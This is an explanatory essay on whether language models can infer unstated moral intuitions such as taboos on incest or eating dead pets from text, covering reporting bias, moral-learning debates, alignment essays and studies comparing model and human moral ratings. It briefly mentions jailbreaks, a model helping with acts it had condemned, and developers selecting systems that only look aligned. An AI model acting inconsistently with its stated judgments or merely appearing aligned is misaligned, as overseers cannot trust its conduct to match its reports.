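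They then tested models trained on that collection, with four possible captions for each picture. The models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on spatial relations and only 11 to 13% on negation, and making them larger did not help. Commercial models did much better on some questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations, but 64.7% on negation, where people score about 100%. Developers don't disclose what these models were trained on, so it is unclear whether the models improved through size or better data. Developers have released far more capable models since.

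Asking people directly for the missing information worked well. When Kamath and colleagues gave captioners ordinary instructions, 2 captions out of 100 contained a negation. When they asked for negations, among other things, 52 did. But captioners who were asked for counts and positions still didn't mention what was absent or what had happened before. Using a language model to write the captions didn't help either, because its captions had the same bias.

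Psychologists ask people what they think of vignettes, such as one about a family that eats its dog, and developers could do the same during post-training. This brings out judgments that people would never have volunteered. But the questioner has to know what to ask, and the instinct blindness that Cosmides and Tooby describe affects the people who write the questions as well as those who answer them.

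Some mistakes about obvious facts have causes other than reporting bias. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested vision-language models by having them match words to positions on a grid of colours. The models agreed with people that bananas are yellow, but they put apples, toads and axolotls on the same blue square. People do not write about blue apples often enough to explain that. The models seem to fall back on this square when they are unsure.

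### Traces of an unstated intuition

What people leave unsaid can still affect what they write. Gordon and Van Durme note that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" reveals what the speaker expected. Moral expectations can show in the same way. In "They were cousins, but they married anyway", the word "but" implies that cousins shouldn't marry.

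The table gives some other traces, with invented examples.

| Trace | Example | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| An insult | A driver shouts "motherfucker" at a man who took his parking space. | Incest is shameful enough to make a strong insult, even when nobody means it literally. |
| A euphemism | People write that they had the dog "put to sleep", but not that they had the wasps put to sleep. | Killing a pet is painful to mention in a way that killing wasps is not. |
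| Something a character hides | A hotel guest checks that the corridor is empty before eating chips from a tray outside someone else's room. | Eating a stranger's leftovers is embarrassing, even if they would go to waste. |
| Something that shocks a narrator | "He was telling jokes, and they hadn't even closed the coffin." | People should not joke beside a dead body. |
| Something nobody proposes | A snowed-in family runs out of food and argues about whether to walk to the village, while the dog sleeps by the stove. | The family does not think of the dog as food. |

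None of these traces is reliable alone. Characters also hide things they aren't ashamed of, such as birthday presents, and some narrators are easily shocked. Insults can outlive the attitudes behind them. Many people who call someone a bastard, for example, have no objection to children born outside marriage. A learner would therefore need many traces that point the same way. Whether a model infers their common cause by learning to predict text is a separate theoretical question.

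The last trace is the hardest to use because proposals can be rare in text for quite different reasons. The snowed-in family doesn't discuss eating the dog because it would feel wrong, and doesn't discuss eating the stove because stoves aren't edible.

### Telling the unthinkable from the impossible

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem with unlikely and impossible events. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, they checked whether five models gave a sensible sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with the roles reversed. The models were right 93 to 98% of the time when the reversed version was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". When it was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they were right 74 to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people. One explanation the researchers offer is reporting bias, since writers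 describe unlikely events disproportionately often but hardly ever describe impossible ones.

In those pairs, one sentence was always ordinary. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made the comparison harder by pairing an odd event with an impossible one. A car could get a parking ticket from an explorer but not from a brake, though the word "brake" fits the topic of cars. On pairs like this, all the base models preferred the impossible sentence at least about half the time. In a separate set of models of different sizes, neither size nor further training brought the score above chance. The test covers only one kind of impossibility, where an object does something only a living thing can do.

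Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, got a more favourable result. They wrote 70 phrases with several endings, such as baking a cake inside an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). People rated the impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, close to zero. The probabilities from five language models still distinguished the improbable, the impossible and the inconceivable. The two findings are compatible, because the more sensible ending in these phrases usually fits the topic better too. A model that relied partly on topic would do well on them and badly on the parking ticket.

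Models may also represent the difference better than their word probabilities show. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found directions in models' internal activity that separate possible, impossible and nonsensical events more reliably than earlier work had suggested. But models can have knowledge and still fail to use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested 12 language models on everyday questions with an unstated requirement, such as that a person who wants to wash a car has to bring it, however short the walk. Irrelevant numbers in the question made the models more likely to overlook the requirement. In many of the failures that Wu and colleagues examined further, the model could supply the missing knowledge once they removed the original framing.

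None of these experiments tested moral judgments, so they apply to the snowed-in family only by analogy. But the dog resembles the brake in one way, because a hungry family makes food and animals relevant. A model that relied too heavily on topic might suggest eating the dog when a human writer would not. The best evidence about the difference between the dog and the stove probably comes from the few stories in which a character suggests eating one of them. The other characters are horrified if he suggests the dog, but think he is insane if he suggests the stove.

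### Who writes about taboos

Incest comes up fairly often in text, but the people who write about it have particular reasons to. Legislators list which relatives may not marry, usually in language that shows no disgust. Doctors discuss the risk of inherited disease. In Sophocles' play, Oedipus blinds himself when he learns that he has married his mother. Pornography presents sex between relatives as exciting, partly because it is forbidden.

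Counting the word "incest" in text can't measure aversion to it. A high count might reflect horror, careful legal drafting or the demand for pornography, while a low count might occur because a strong aversion can keep people from raising the subject. Gordon and Van Durme observe that reporting bias varies by genre, and taboos are an extreme case because so few mentions of them come from ordinary conversation.

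A language model predicts each word from the text before it, so it can learn that a statute on incest goes on to name a penalty and that a pornographic story about incest goes on to describe a willing couple. A base model's answer about whether incest is wrong may therefore depend on which kind of document the question resembles. Developers also often try to filter pornography out of their training text, which removes much of the writing that treats incest as appealing and perhaps some that condemns it.

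The second complication is that training text includes moral psychology. Haidt reported what most people think of a family that eats its dog, and textbooks, lecture notes and blog posts have repeated the finding. A model can learn it like any other published fact, without inferring it from insults or shocked narrators. This contaminates particular tests, but the text also includes general theories. A model that has learned a theory of purity could apply it to a story that no psychologist has used.

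A model that gives the right answer about a moral intuition may have learned it from a few hundred pages of psychology or from the way everyone else writes, and the answer alone does not show which. There is nothing wrong with learning it from psychology, but psychologists have described only some tacit intuitions, mainly those that someone happened to notice and could turn into a memorable story. A model can learn the others only from indirect traces in text. Researchers who want to test whether a model has learned one of these have to describe it first, and once they publish the description, developers may include it in the training text of the next model.

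## Arguments about whether prediction can recover what is never stated

A novelist who finds sex between siblings repellent may never say so in writing, but the feeling can still affect how the novelist describes two siblings in bed. A language model has only the description. Simple arithmetic partly answers the question of whether the model can infer the feeling from it.

### Working back from text to its cause

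Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word can infer what sort of person probably wrote the passage, including their beliefs, goals and intentions, and use this to predict how the passage continues. The training documents give no direct evidence of anyone's state of mind, but what the writers thought and wanted shaped what they wrote, and knowing a cause makes its effects easier to predict. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17. Storing the series as "the prime numbers" is more efficient than memorising it, and the shorter description can also be used to work out the next number.

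Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that a narrator has a hidden aversion to some kind of scene. A narrator with the aversion describes such a scene coldly with probability 0.9, and one without it does so with probability 0.6, since narrators can be cold for other reasons. The reader reads ten such scenes and finds nine cold and one warm.

Each cold scene is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the narrator has the aversion, and the warm scene is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times as likely. Multiplying these gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁹ × 0.25, or about 9.6. The odds move from 1:1 to 9.6:1, so the probability that the narrator has the aversion is about 0.91, even though the narrator never mentioned it. A hundred scenes in the same proportion would raise the odds to several billion to one.

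Training rewards this inference. If half of all narrators have the aversion, a model that treats them all alike does best by giving coldness a probability of 0.75 in every scene, with an average penalty of about 0.56 per scene. If its predictions instead took into account which narrators had the aversion, the penalty could fall to about 0.50. After the ten scenes above, the best available prediction is that the eleventh will be cold with probability 0.87.

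The calculation assumes that the scenes are independent. If the nine cold scenes were copies of a single passage, they would count as one, and the probability of the aversion would fall to 0.27. The calculation also starts with two known types of narrator, whereas an untrained network has to discover that there are types. It couldn't do this if each narrator contributed one scene and no other text, because 75% of the scenes would be cold whether the narrators were an even mixture of the two types or were all cold 75% of the time. With two scenes per narrator, both would be cold 58.5% of the time in the mixture and 56.25% of the time in the uniform population, a small difference that would be detectable in a large collection of text.

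The clearest evidence *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* cites for this kind of learning comes from small models trained on lists of board game moves. The models came to represent features of the game that the lists left out. But a game board is an unusually easy hidden cause to infer, because the moves so far determine the position exactly, whereas ten cold scenes don't determine what a narrator feels.

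Training also favours any shortcut that predicts as well as the real cause. A model might learn only that prose turns cold when "sister" and "bed" appear close together. In most novels this would work about as well as knowing about the aversion to incest. It would fail in a novel whose last chapter reveals that a married couple are brother and sister, because the couple's earlier scenes don't put those words together. Few novels are like that, so relying on the shortcut adds little to the model's average prediction error.

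### What more text cannot settle

If narrators without the aversion are also cold with probability 0.9, every scene has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many scenes there are. If an intuition makes no difference to what people write, no method can recover it from their writing.

More text does help when the traces are only faint. If the probabilities were 0.61 and 0.60, a reader would typically need about 11,000 scenes to become as confident as ten scenes made them in the earlier example. Language models train on enough text to make this possible for common subjects. For rarer ones, such as families eating their pets, 11,000 independent scenes may not exist, especially since people tend not to write down what is obvious (reporting bias).

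Two different intuitions can also have the same effect on a text. Some narrators may be cold because incest disgusts them, and others because they worry that readers will think they approve of it. Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 0.3 for disgust, 0.2 for worry and 0.5 for neither, and that disgusted and worried narrators are equally likely to write coldly. After the same ten scenes, the probabilities are about 0.54, 0.36 and 0.09. The reader has learned that the narrator is probably either disgusted or worried, but disgust is still one and a half times as likely as worry.

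Other kinds of writing, such as anonymous diaries, might distinguish a narrator's disgust from worry about being found out, since only the worry should ease when the narrator is anonymous. The difference matters for an AI system that acts on people's behalf, because a model that had learned only the worry would predict that people don't mind as long as nobody finds out.

Researchers have tried to state in general terms when next-word prediction recovers hidden causes. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) analyses whether the data determine the hidden concepts behind a text, apart from differences that the data could never reveal. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that, under two conditions, the numbers a model computes from a passage are a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts behind it. The first, called diversity, is that the possible next words depend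 on the concepts in enough different ways to separate the concepts' contributions. The second is that the passage leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts.

The second condition is hard to meet for tacit intuitions. In the narrator example, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a coin toss, and still has 0.45 bits after ten scenes. A detective story usually reveals who died, but seldom whether the narrator would feel sick at the thought of marrying a cousin. The theorem offers no guarantee in such cases, though it doesn't show that models fail in them.

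Good predictions don't fully determine what happens inside a model either. *All or None* (2024) considers models that give identical probabilities for every next word. Earlier results guarantee that the models' internal representations match, up to a reversible linear transformation, if a diversity condition holds and the representations have the same number of dimensions. *All or None* drops both requirements and still finds a looser form of equivalence. These results compare language models with each other, so they don't imply that a model that perfectly predicts people's reactions represents them as a person's brain does.

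### When everyone has the intuition

Andreas's argument is most convincing for things that vary between authors, such as political beliefs, but some tacit moral intuitions may be nearly universal. If every narrator has the aversion, each is cold with probability 0.9. A model that learns this figure can predict as well as possible without representing the aversion as something a person could lack.

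A model can still learn when people react this way, because even writers who share the same reactions describe different situations. No author has lived without gravity, but a model can learn about gravity from passages in which cups fall and balloons rise. Similarly, narrators who write coldly about siblings kissing may write warmly about newlyweds. To predict both scenes, a model has to learn which features of a situation matter to people.

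It is harder to learn what someone without the aversion would do. Some sources describe this, including psychiatric case reports, histories of Roman Egypt and novels with unfeeling narrators. But most of those novels are by people with ordinary feelings, who had to guess what lacking them would be like.

### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Psychologists and philosophers had a similar argument about children long before language models existed. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language, so some of it must be innate. This is called the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, and John Mikhail, a legal scholar, makes the same argument about morality. Children come to draw distinctions that nobody explains to them, such as the one between making a classmate cry to create a diversion and setting off a fire alarm while knowing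 that it will make the classmate cry. What parents say, such as "don't make her cry", fits many possible rules. Since children nevertheless arrive at similar ones, Mikhail concludes that they are born with a moral grammar.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, reply that children could infer such distinctions from a few ambiguous examples. They rely on the size principle, according to which the narrowest hypothesis that fits the evidence is usually the most probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a ten-sided die would be very unlikely to. If there is one die of each size, the friend is about 460 times as likely to have picked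 the six-sided die as the ten-sided one, and the chance that it was the six-sided die is about 83%.

Suppose a child hears five examples of someone breaking a rule, and in each one the person actively causes harm. The rule might forbid only causing harm, or it might also forbid allowing harm. If it forbade both, and both were equally common among examples, the chance that all five would involve causing harm would be 1 in 32. If it forbade only causing harm, every example would involve causing harm. The examples therefore favour the narrower rule by 32 to 1, even though nobody told the child that allowing harm was acceptable.

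In experiments with made-up rules, people generalised narrowly. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, participants who saw examples of people causing an outcome applied the rule to new actions and new outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. Participants applied the rule to such failures only if the examples had included some.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) point out in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough. By the arithmetic above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so participants probably expected narrow rules from the start. A nativist can say that this expectation is innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire it from the other rules they have learned, most of which concern what people do rather than what they allow. In their studies, participants who first learned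 three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read a new rule the same way, and three such rules had more effect than one. However, the participants had already lived with rules for years, so the studies show that experience can change the expectation but not that experience created it.

The reply to Mikhail has other gaps. It assumes that the child already has concepts such as intention, cause and wrongness. It also deals mainly with fairly simple distinctions, whereas ordinary morality includes self-defence, negligence and duties to rescue. Still, Mikhail's premise that children get too little evidence is open to dispute. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that adults organise the environment in which children learn, and that no persuasive version of the poverty argument applies to morality.

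The size principle is less reliable for a language model because it assumes the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids, and writers tend to choose dramatic ones. If cases of allowing harm made up only a tenth of the examples people mention, even though the rule forbids them just as firmly, five cases of causing harm would favour the narrow rule by only 1.7 to 1. A model that did not correct for this would be far too confident in the narrow rule.

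Silence about an act can also mislead a learner. May describes Nichols's view that people learn to treat anything as permitted unless a rule forbids it, because teachers usually mention what is forbidden. That assumption is sensible for school rules, but a learner who applied it to tacit intuitions would conclude that families may eat their dead pets, because no one has stated a rule against it.

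*Learning social rules* objects that moral rules, unlike arbitrary ones, have purposes, which people can examine in order to extend or correct the rules. This objection is fair for voting rights or loopholes in tax law, but it is weaker for tacit intuitions, because people often can't say what purpose their reaction serves. A model that learned only which cases provoke the reaction might therefore miss little that people could have told it.

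### What a model's success would show about children

If a base model reproduced an intuition that hardly anyone states, this would show that human writing contains enough information for that kind of learner to predict it, but not that children learn it the same way. By the age of ten, a child has heard perhaps tens of millions of words, while large language models train on trillions. Children can also learn from their parents and siblings and from physical experience.

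If a language model learned a moral intuition from text, that would not be evidence against the intuition being innate in people. An aversion people are born with affects what they write, and a model trained on their writing can learn those effects without sharing the biology that produced them.

May suggests that evidence against Nichols's theory could come from AI systems that fail to learn moral rules under the same conditions as children. Current language models don't learn under those conditions, so their failures provide little evidence about the theory. A more relevant experiment would train a model on roughly the amount and kind of speech a child hears. If the model learned to distinguish intended from foreseen harm, that would count against Mikhail's claim that children get too little evidence to learn the distinction. If it failed, the case for nativism would be stronger, though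 the model might have failed because it lacked nonverbal experience, such as seeing a classmate cry.

### Finding values inside a predictor

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, ask the same question about human values in general, of which tacit moral intuitions are a small part. *Human Values*, an index of essays on the forum LessWrong, defines these values as the things people care about and would want a superintelligent AI to look after.

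In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth distinguishes between a model containing human values and people being able to locate those values in it. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so in one sense it would contain their values. But nobody could point to the values among the molecules and tell an AI to pursue them.

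Wentworth thinks neural networks may make it easier to recover unstated values because they can't track every molecule. They have to summarise, and a good summary keeps the information that is relevant far away. The concept "tree", for example, discards the exact position of each cell and keeps what helps predict other trees. Networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal signal for trees, and Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of them would develop a similarly simple one for human values.

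Developers could then train the network on rough data about what people want. The easiest way for it to score well might be to use the model of human values it already has. The data would have to be good enough to make that model useful, but too noisy for the network to learn exactly how they were collected and aim for that instead. Wentworth thinks this middle range may not exist, and puts the chance of success at 10 to 20% even if the simple signal is there, and at about 10% for the whole path in the short term. The main danger is that developers, by keeping whatever seems to work, select systems that only look aligned.

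The argument is more persuasive for values in general than for tacit intuitions. A summary keeps information that matters elsewhere and drops details that don't, such as the pattern of bark on a particular tree. People's dislike of pain affects almost everything they write, so keeping it improves prediction. Their dislike of eating dead pets affects very little of what they write, so a network could have an excellent signal for human values that omitted this dislike. The raters who supplied the rough data might never think to correct the omission.

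### How much the genome can specify

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that evolution mostly could not have written moral intuitions directly into the genome. If he is right, researchers mostly can't study these intuitions there instead of in text. A person learns the concept of death, and it probably doesn't end up in a predictable place in the brain, so the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. It can specify simpler things, such as a circuit that responds to something like a cute face. Turner infers that most values arise when a learning brain builds on simple inborn signals.

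*The heritability of human values* is an essay that uses genetics to criticise a related theory. A commenter on the essay roughly estimates that it might take thousands of lines of code to describe the inborn reward system, but millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants.

Twin studies are a weak objection. They find that genes account for part of the difference between people's values, but genes also influence mathematical ability without encoding algebra. A better objection is that the genome might identify a learned concept by example, much as someone could find the "tree" signal in a network by showing it ten trees. By October 2024 Turner had also become less certain, putting the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at 30%, up from 3% two years earlier.

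The Westermarck effect fits Turner's view fairly well. Lieberman and colleagues argue that the aversion relies on cues such as years spent living together, not on an inborn concept of "sibling". The maternal cue fits less well, because recognising one's own mother caring for a newborn takes more than a simple detector. If Turner is right, a text-trained model has access to much of what people learn but not to the inborn signals that made them learn it.

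In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay from December 2025, Roger Dearnaley proposes using evolutionary psychology to define "human values" for AI systems. Human values are then whatever preferences people evolved to have, and the AI's job is to find out what these are. Evolved moral intuitions give clear answers on some questions, among which Dearnaley lists incest and fairness, but leave others open, so many different sets of goals would be compatible with them.

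This would give an AI something to check text against. In principle, it could predict an aversion that people had never written about. But Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, and that people sometimes want to overrule their evolved preferences, such as a taste for sugar. One commenter objected that evolved values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's tribe, which are dangerous to teach a powerful AI.

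An AI that derived the moral rule against incest directly from Westermarck's mechanism would get it wrong, since the kibbutz rankings suggest that people judge mostly by whether a couple are socially regarded as siblings. To predict what people condemn, the AI would need to know their culture's rules as well as their evolutionary history, and those rules are easier to find in text.

### Knowing values and having them

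Even if a model recovered human intuitions completely, it might not be guided by them. Similarly, an anthropologist can predict which foods a community will find disgusting without being disgusted by them.

Some critics point to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They argue that if text can make a model behave badly, the model has not internalised good values, however well it describes them. This sets a high standard for internalising a value. People also abandon their values under enough pressure or manipulation, and we don't usually conclude that they never had any. A more modest conclusion is that having a value is a matter of degree, and that one measure is how much pressure it takes to make someone act against it.

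The opposing view is that a developer mostly needs an accurate description of human values. A developer could use one model to predict what people would find wrong, and build a larger system that refuses to act when the model predicts that people would object. The model would not need to hold those values itself. But the system would be only as good as the predictions, and training the model on what people say about their values could teach it the values they like to profess. This training might teach it nothing about tacit intuitions, because people say so little about them.

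The difference between knowing about an aversion and having one is especially clear in base models. Dearnaley compares a base model to a stage on which many characters appear, each with its own drives, while the stage has none. In the narrator example, after nine cold scenes and one warm one, a good predictor writes the next scene coldly with probability 0.87, because this narrator is likely to write that way. If the text showed that the narrator had no aversion, the probability would be 0.6. The predictor has learned how the aversion affects both narrators' writing, and nothing in the training objective makes it favor either one.

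## How people and models rate harmless taboos

Harmless taboos are acts that most people condemn even when they are described as hurting nobody. Much of the evidence on them comes from a few short stories. The best known is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during their college holidays. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide it would be interesting to have sex. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark uses a condom too. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Readers then say whether it was OK.

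Haidt, Björklund and Murphy put this story to 31 students at the University of Virginia and described the interviews in an unpublished manuscript in 2000. The interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception, and if a student mentioned hurt feelings, the interviewer said that nobody had been harmed. Only 20% of the students said at the start that the sex was OK, and 32% said so at the end. About two-thirds still condemned it after hearing their reasons rejected, and many were morally dumbfounded, meaning they said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was.

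The students also judged a story about a woman who works in a pathology lab and cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse, and the standard "Heinz" dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, university lecture notes that quote the manuscript, students were much more likely to say that something was "just wrong" about the incest than about the theft. In a follow-up, half the participants did an attention task during the interview. This group was dumbfounded more often than the others, but reached the same verdicts and was no easier to persuade. This is what one would expect if finding reasons takes effort and the verdict doesn't depend on them.

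This famous finding rested on little evidence. Cillian McHugh noted in his doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), that the direct evidence still came from this one study.

### Do people believe that nobody was hurt?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that students condemned the siblings because they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They were much less willing to believe that the siblings would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), or that there would be no bad consequences for them or the people close to them (20).

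The researchers then repeated Haidt's interview, with some changes, on 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. The interviewer told most of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, but they gave up most of their reasons, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standards they were dumbfounded. Yet at the end of the interview, all 21 said they could not believe the sex would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most of the students who had contradicted themselves said they had felt pressed to answer as if the act were harmless, or had assumed they were supposed to.

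In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they had no reason left for their verdict. They surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. Most of the students either doubted that the act was harmless or thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Only 14 held neither view, and four of them condemned the siblings. The researchers interviewed these four about the inconsistency. One withdrew the verdict, and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. A third said he had only meant that society disapproves. The last kept his verdict and could not or would not resolve the contradiction, so the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

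Doubts about the siblings' future relationship also predicted the students' verdicts better than disgust did. But the students reported their disgust about six weeks after giving their verdicts, so their reports are weak evidence of what they felt when they first read the story.

People may also expect harm because they already think an act is wrong. Kurt Gray and colleagues have found that people quickly infer a victim when they see a wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their studies, but they argue that someone who sincerely expects the siblings to suffer has a reason to object, wherever the expectation came from.

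Other psychologists have argued that it can be reasonable to condemn a risky act even if it turned out to be harmless, as people do when a drunk driver gets home safely. The psychologists asked 238 Americans about two modified stories, one about first cousins who have sex on holiday and one about a woman who eats human flesh. Those who thought harm had been more likely tended to judge the act more wrong, with correlations of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibalism. These correlations alone don't show that perceived risk affects judgment, since condemning an act could also make people imagine risks. But in a later experiment, people gave harsher verdicts after being prompted to think briefly about what could have gone wrong, so perceived risk does have some influence.

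### The case for dumbfounding

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that agreeing with a reason is different from basing a judgment on it. Someone who ticks a box saying the siblings might be hurt may not have thought of that before reading the question. In their first study, participants wrote down their reasons before seeing any list, and the researchers excluded only those who both mentioned a reason and endorsed it. In the second, they also checked whether people applied the idea of harm consistently in other situations, and few did. In both studies, some people still condemned the act and chose a statement admitting they had no reason.

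McHugh and colleagues also dispute the figure of 1 in 53. Before the final interviews it was 4 in 53, which is significantly more than zero. Three of the four changed or explained away their answers only after a researcher confronted them with the inconsistency. The social pressure that might make people look dumbfounded could also have made these three look consistent.

*Moral Dumbfounding* raises a different objection. Haidt predicted that harmless taboos would dumbfound people more often than harmful acts would, but Royzman and colleagues did not compare the two.

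Later research has also found dumbfounding outside the West. *Just wrong?*, three studies by McHugh and others, found it in Chinese and Indian samples and in a mixed sample mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Dumbfounding may be less common for other kinds of wrongdoing. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, points out that most of the stories involve disgust, which people find harder to justify than anger. In one experiment on harmful acts, most participants failed to justify their judgments for only one of three moral principles. For another, 19% failed.

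How often dumbfounding occurs therefore depends heavily on what counts as having a reason. Critics and defenders do agree that many people abandon their stated reasons under questioning but keep their verdict. This makes their explanations a poor guide to what the verdict depends on.

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers an explanation that is especially relevant to learning from text: people are sure that incest is wrong because they have heard it so consistently, and they lack reasons because they have hardly ever heard any. People argue about many moral questions and pick up reasons as they do, but when incest comes up, someone says it is wrong and changes the subject. The article mentions a Scottish parliamentary committee that dismissed a call to legalise incest without discussing it.

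### Models judge the dead dog

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gave stories about harmless taboos to three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models' verdicts resembled people's but were slightly more lenient. They condemned the acts less, and were less inclined to say that someone should prevent them. (In a second study, GPT-5 often helped with acts that it had condemned.)

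The researchers also tested whether judgments of wrongness could be predicted from how bothersome or how harmful the models rated an act. The bothersomeness ratings predicted these judgments, but the harm ratings did not. Haidt had reported a similar result for people, whose verdicts depended more on whether seeing the act would bother them than on whether they thought it harmful. The models therefore reproduced a relationship between people's judgments as well as the judgments themselves. That relationship is harder to reproduce by memorising that most people disapprove of eating dogs.

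A model can rate an act as bothersome without being bothered by it. It may be predicting what a person would say. It may also treat "this would bother people" and "this is wrong" as two ways of expressing the same disapproval, in which case one rating would predict the other.

This comparison is also biased against harm as a predictor of condemnation, because the stories describe acts that hurt nobody. If a model accepts this and rates the harm as 1 out of 7 every time, its harm ratings can't predict which act it will condemn most, even if harm strongly affects its moral judgments in other cases. People's harm ratings are likely to vary more, because many people don't believe the acts are harmless.

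Models' ratings do track harm when some acts are more harmful than others. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models stories about cruelty, cheating and violations of purity. Steering the models towards disgust made them condemn the acts more strongly, an effect some studies have also found in people. But their condemnation still tracked how harmful they judged each act to be, particularly in models that reason before they answer. The two results are compatible, because a model might use harm to distinguish beating someone from eating a dead dog, and something closer to disgust to distinguish eating the dog from cleaning a toilet with a flag.

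### Purity compared with other kinds of wrong

The models' leniency might be limited to a few strange stories. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used a much wider set of 116 one-sentence vignettes, which other researchers had written to fit Haidt's moral foundations theory. In one purity vignette, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their answers with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

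On average, the models rated violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious than people did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious. The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers deliberately train into their models. The models still ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did.

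This result agrees with the leniency in the dead-dog study. The models were harsher than people about cruelty and cheating, which makes it less likely that they are lenient about everything. They seem to give less weight than people do to the moral rules that are hardest to justify by pointing to a victim.

Kirgis also found that, for almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. The evidence is a chart that reduces each model's average scores to two numbers, one of which depends mainly on loyalty. Kirgis describes the more capable models as giving less weight to loyalty and authority, and more to care, fairness and liberty. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models give less weight to purity as they improve. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

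*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a contrasting earlier finding that larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. Both findings could be right if larger models learn more about what people think but post-training changes which views they express. Kirgis notes that models from the same company gave similar ratings, which post-training could explain. But a company's models may also share much of their training text, and Kirgis's study did not compare models before and after post-training.

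### How ratings can correlate without agreeing

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral judgments correlated highly with people's, and psychologists began to discuss whether language models could replace human participants. That year, Nie and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people less than half the time about whether acts were permissible. The studies used different tasks, and the first measured correlation while the second measured agreement.

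In research described in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and asked two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, to predict the average ratings. The predictions correlated highly with the real averages but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

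The invented ratings below show how this can happen. They run from 0 (very good) to 10 (very bad), with 5 as neutral.

| Act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Giving blood | 1 | 0 |
| Carrying a stranger's shopping | 2 | 1 |
| Wearing odd socks | 5 | 4 |
| Cleaning a toilet with the national flag | 6 | 7 |
| Eating the family's dead dog | 7 | 6 |
| Having sex with a sibling, as Julie and Mark did | 8 | 5 |
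| Stealing from a friend | 8 | 10 |
| Beating up a stranger | 9 | 10 |

The model's ratings differ from people's by one to three points on every act. The correlation is still 0.91, because correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and most of the variation here is between giving blood and beating someone up. Any model whose ratings separate those two acts correctly will get a high correlation.

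The three taboos in the middle of the table matter most for tacit intuitions. People rate the incest as the worst and the flag as the least bad, while the model ranks the three in reverse order. The correlation for these three acts alone would be −1. A high correlation across many kinds of act is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how people feel about taboos. Calculating the correlation among the taboos alone, and also reporting the average difference, is more informative.

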